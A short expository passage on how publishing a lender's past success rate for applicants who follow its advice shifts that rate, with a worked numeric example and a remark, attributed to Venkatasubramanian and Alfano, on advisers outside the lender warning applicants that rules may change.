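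Publishing last year's success rate can also change this year's. Suppose 60 places are open to followers, and the number of people who follow the advice is 150 times the published rate. If the lender publishes a rate of 80%, 120 people will follow the advice and half of them will succeed. If it then publishes 50%, 75 people will follow the advice and 80% will succeed. The lender would mislead applicants every year by accurately reporting the previous year's rate. The only rate that would remain accurate after publication is about 63%, which attracts about 95 followers for the 60 places. To find it, the lender would have to know how strongly people respond to the published rate.

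Advisers outside the lender, such as consultants and coaches, can promise even less, because they cannot hold a cut-off fixed or reserve a place. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano say that such advisers should at least warn people very clearly that the rules may change.
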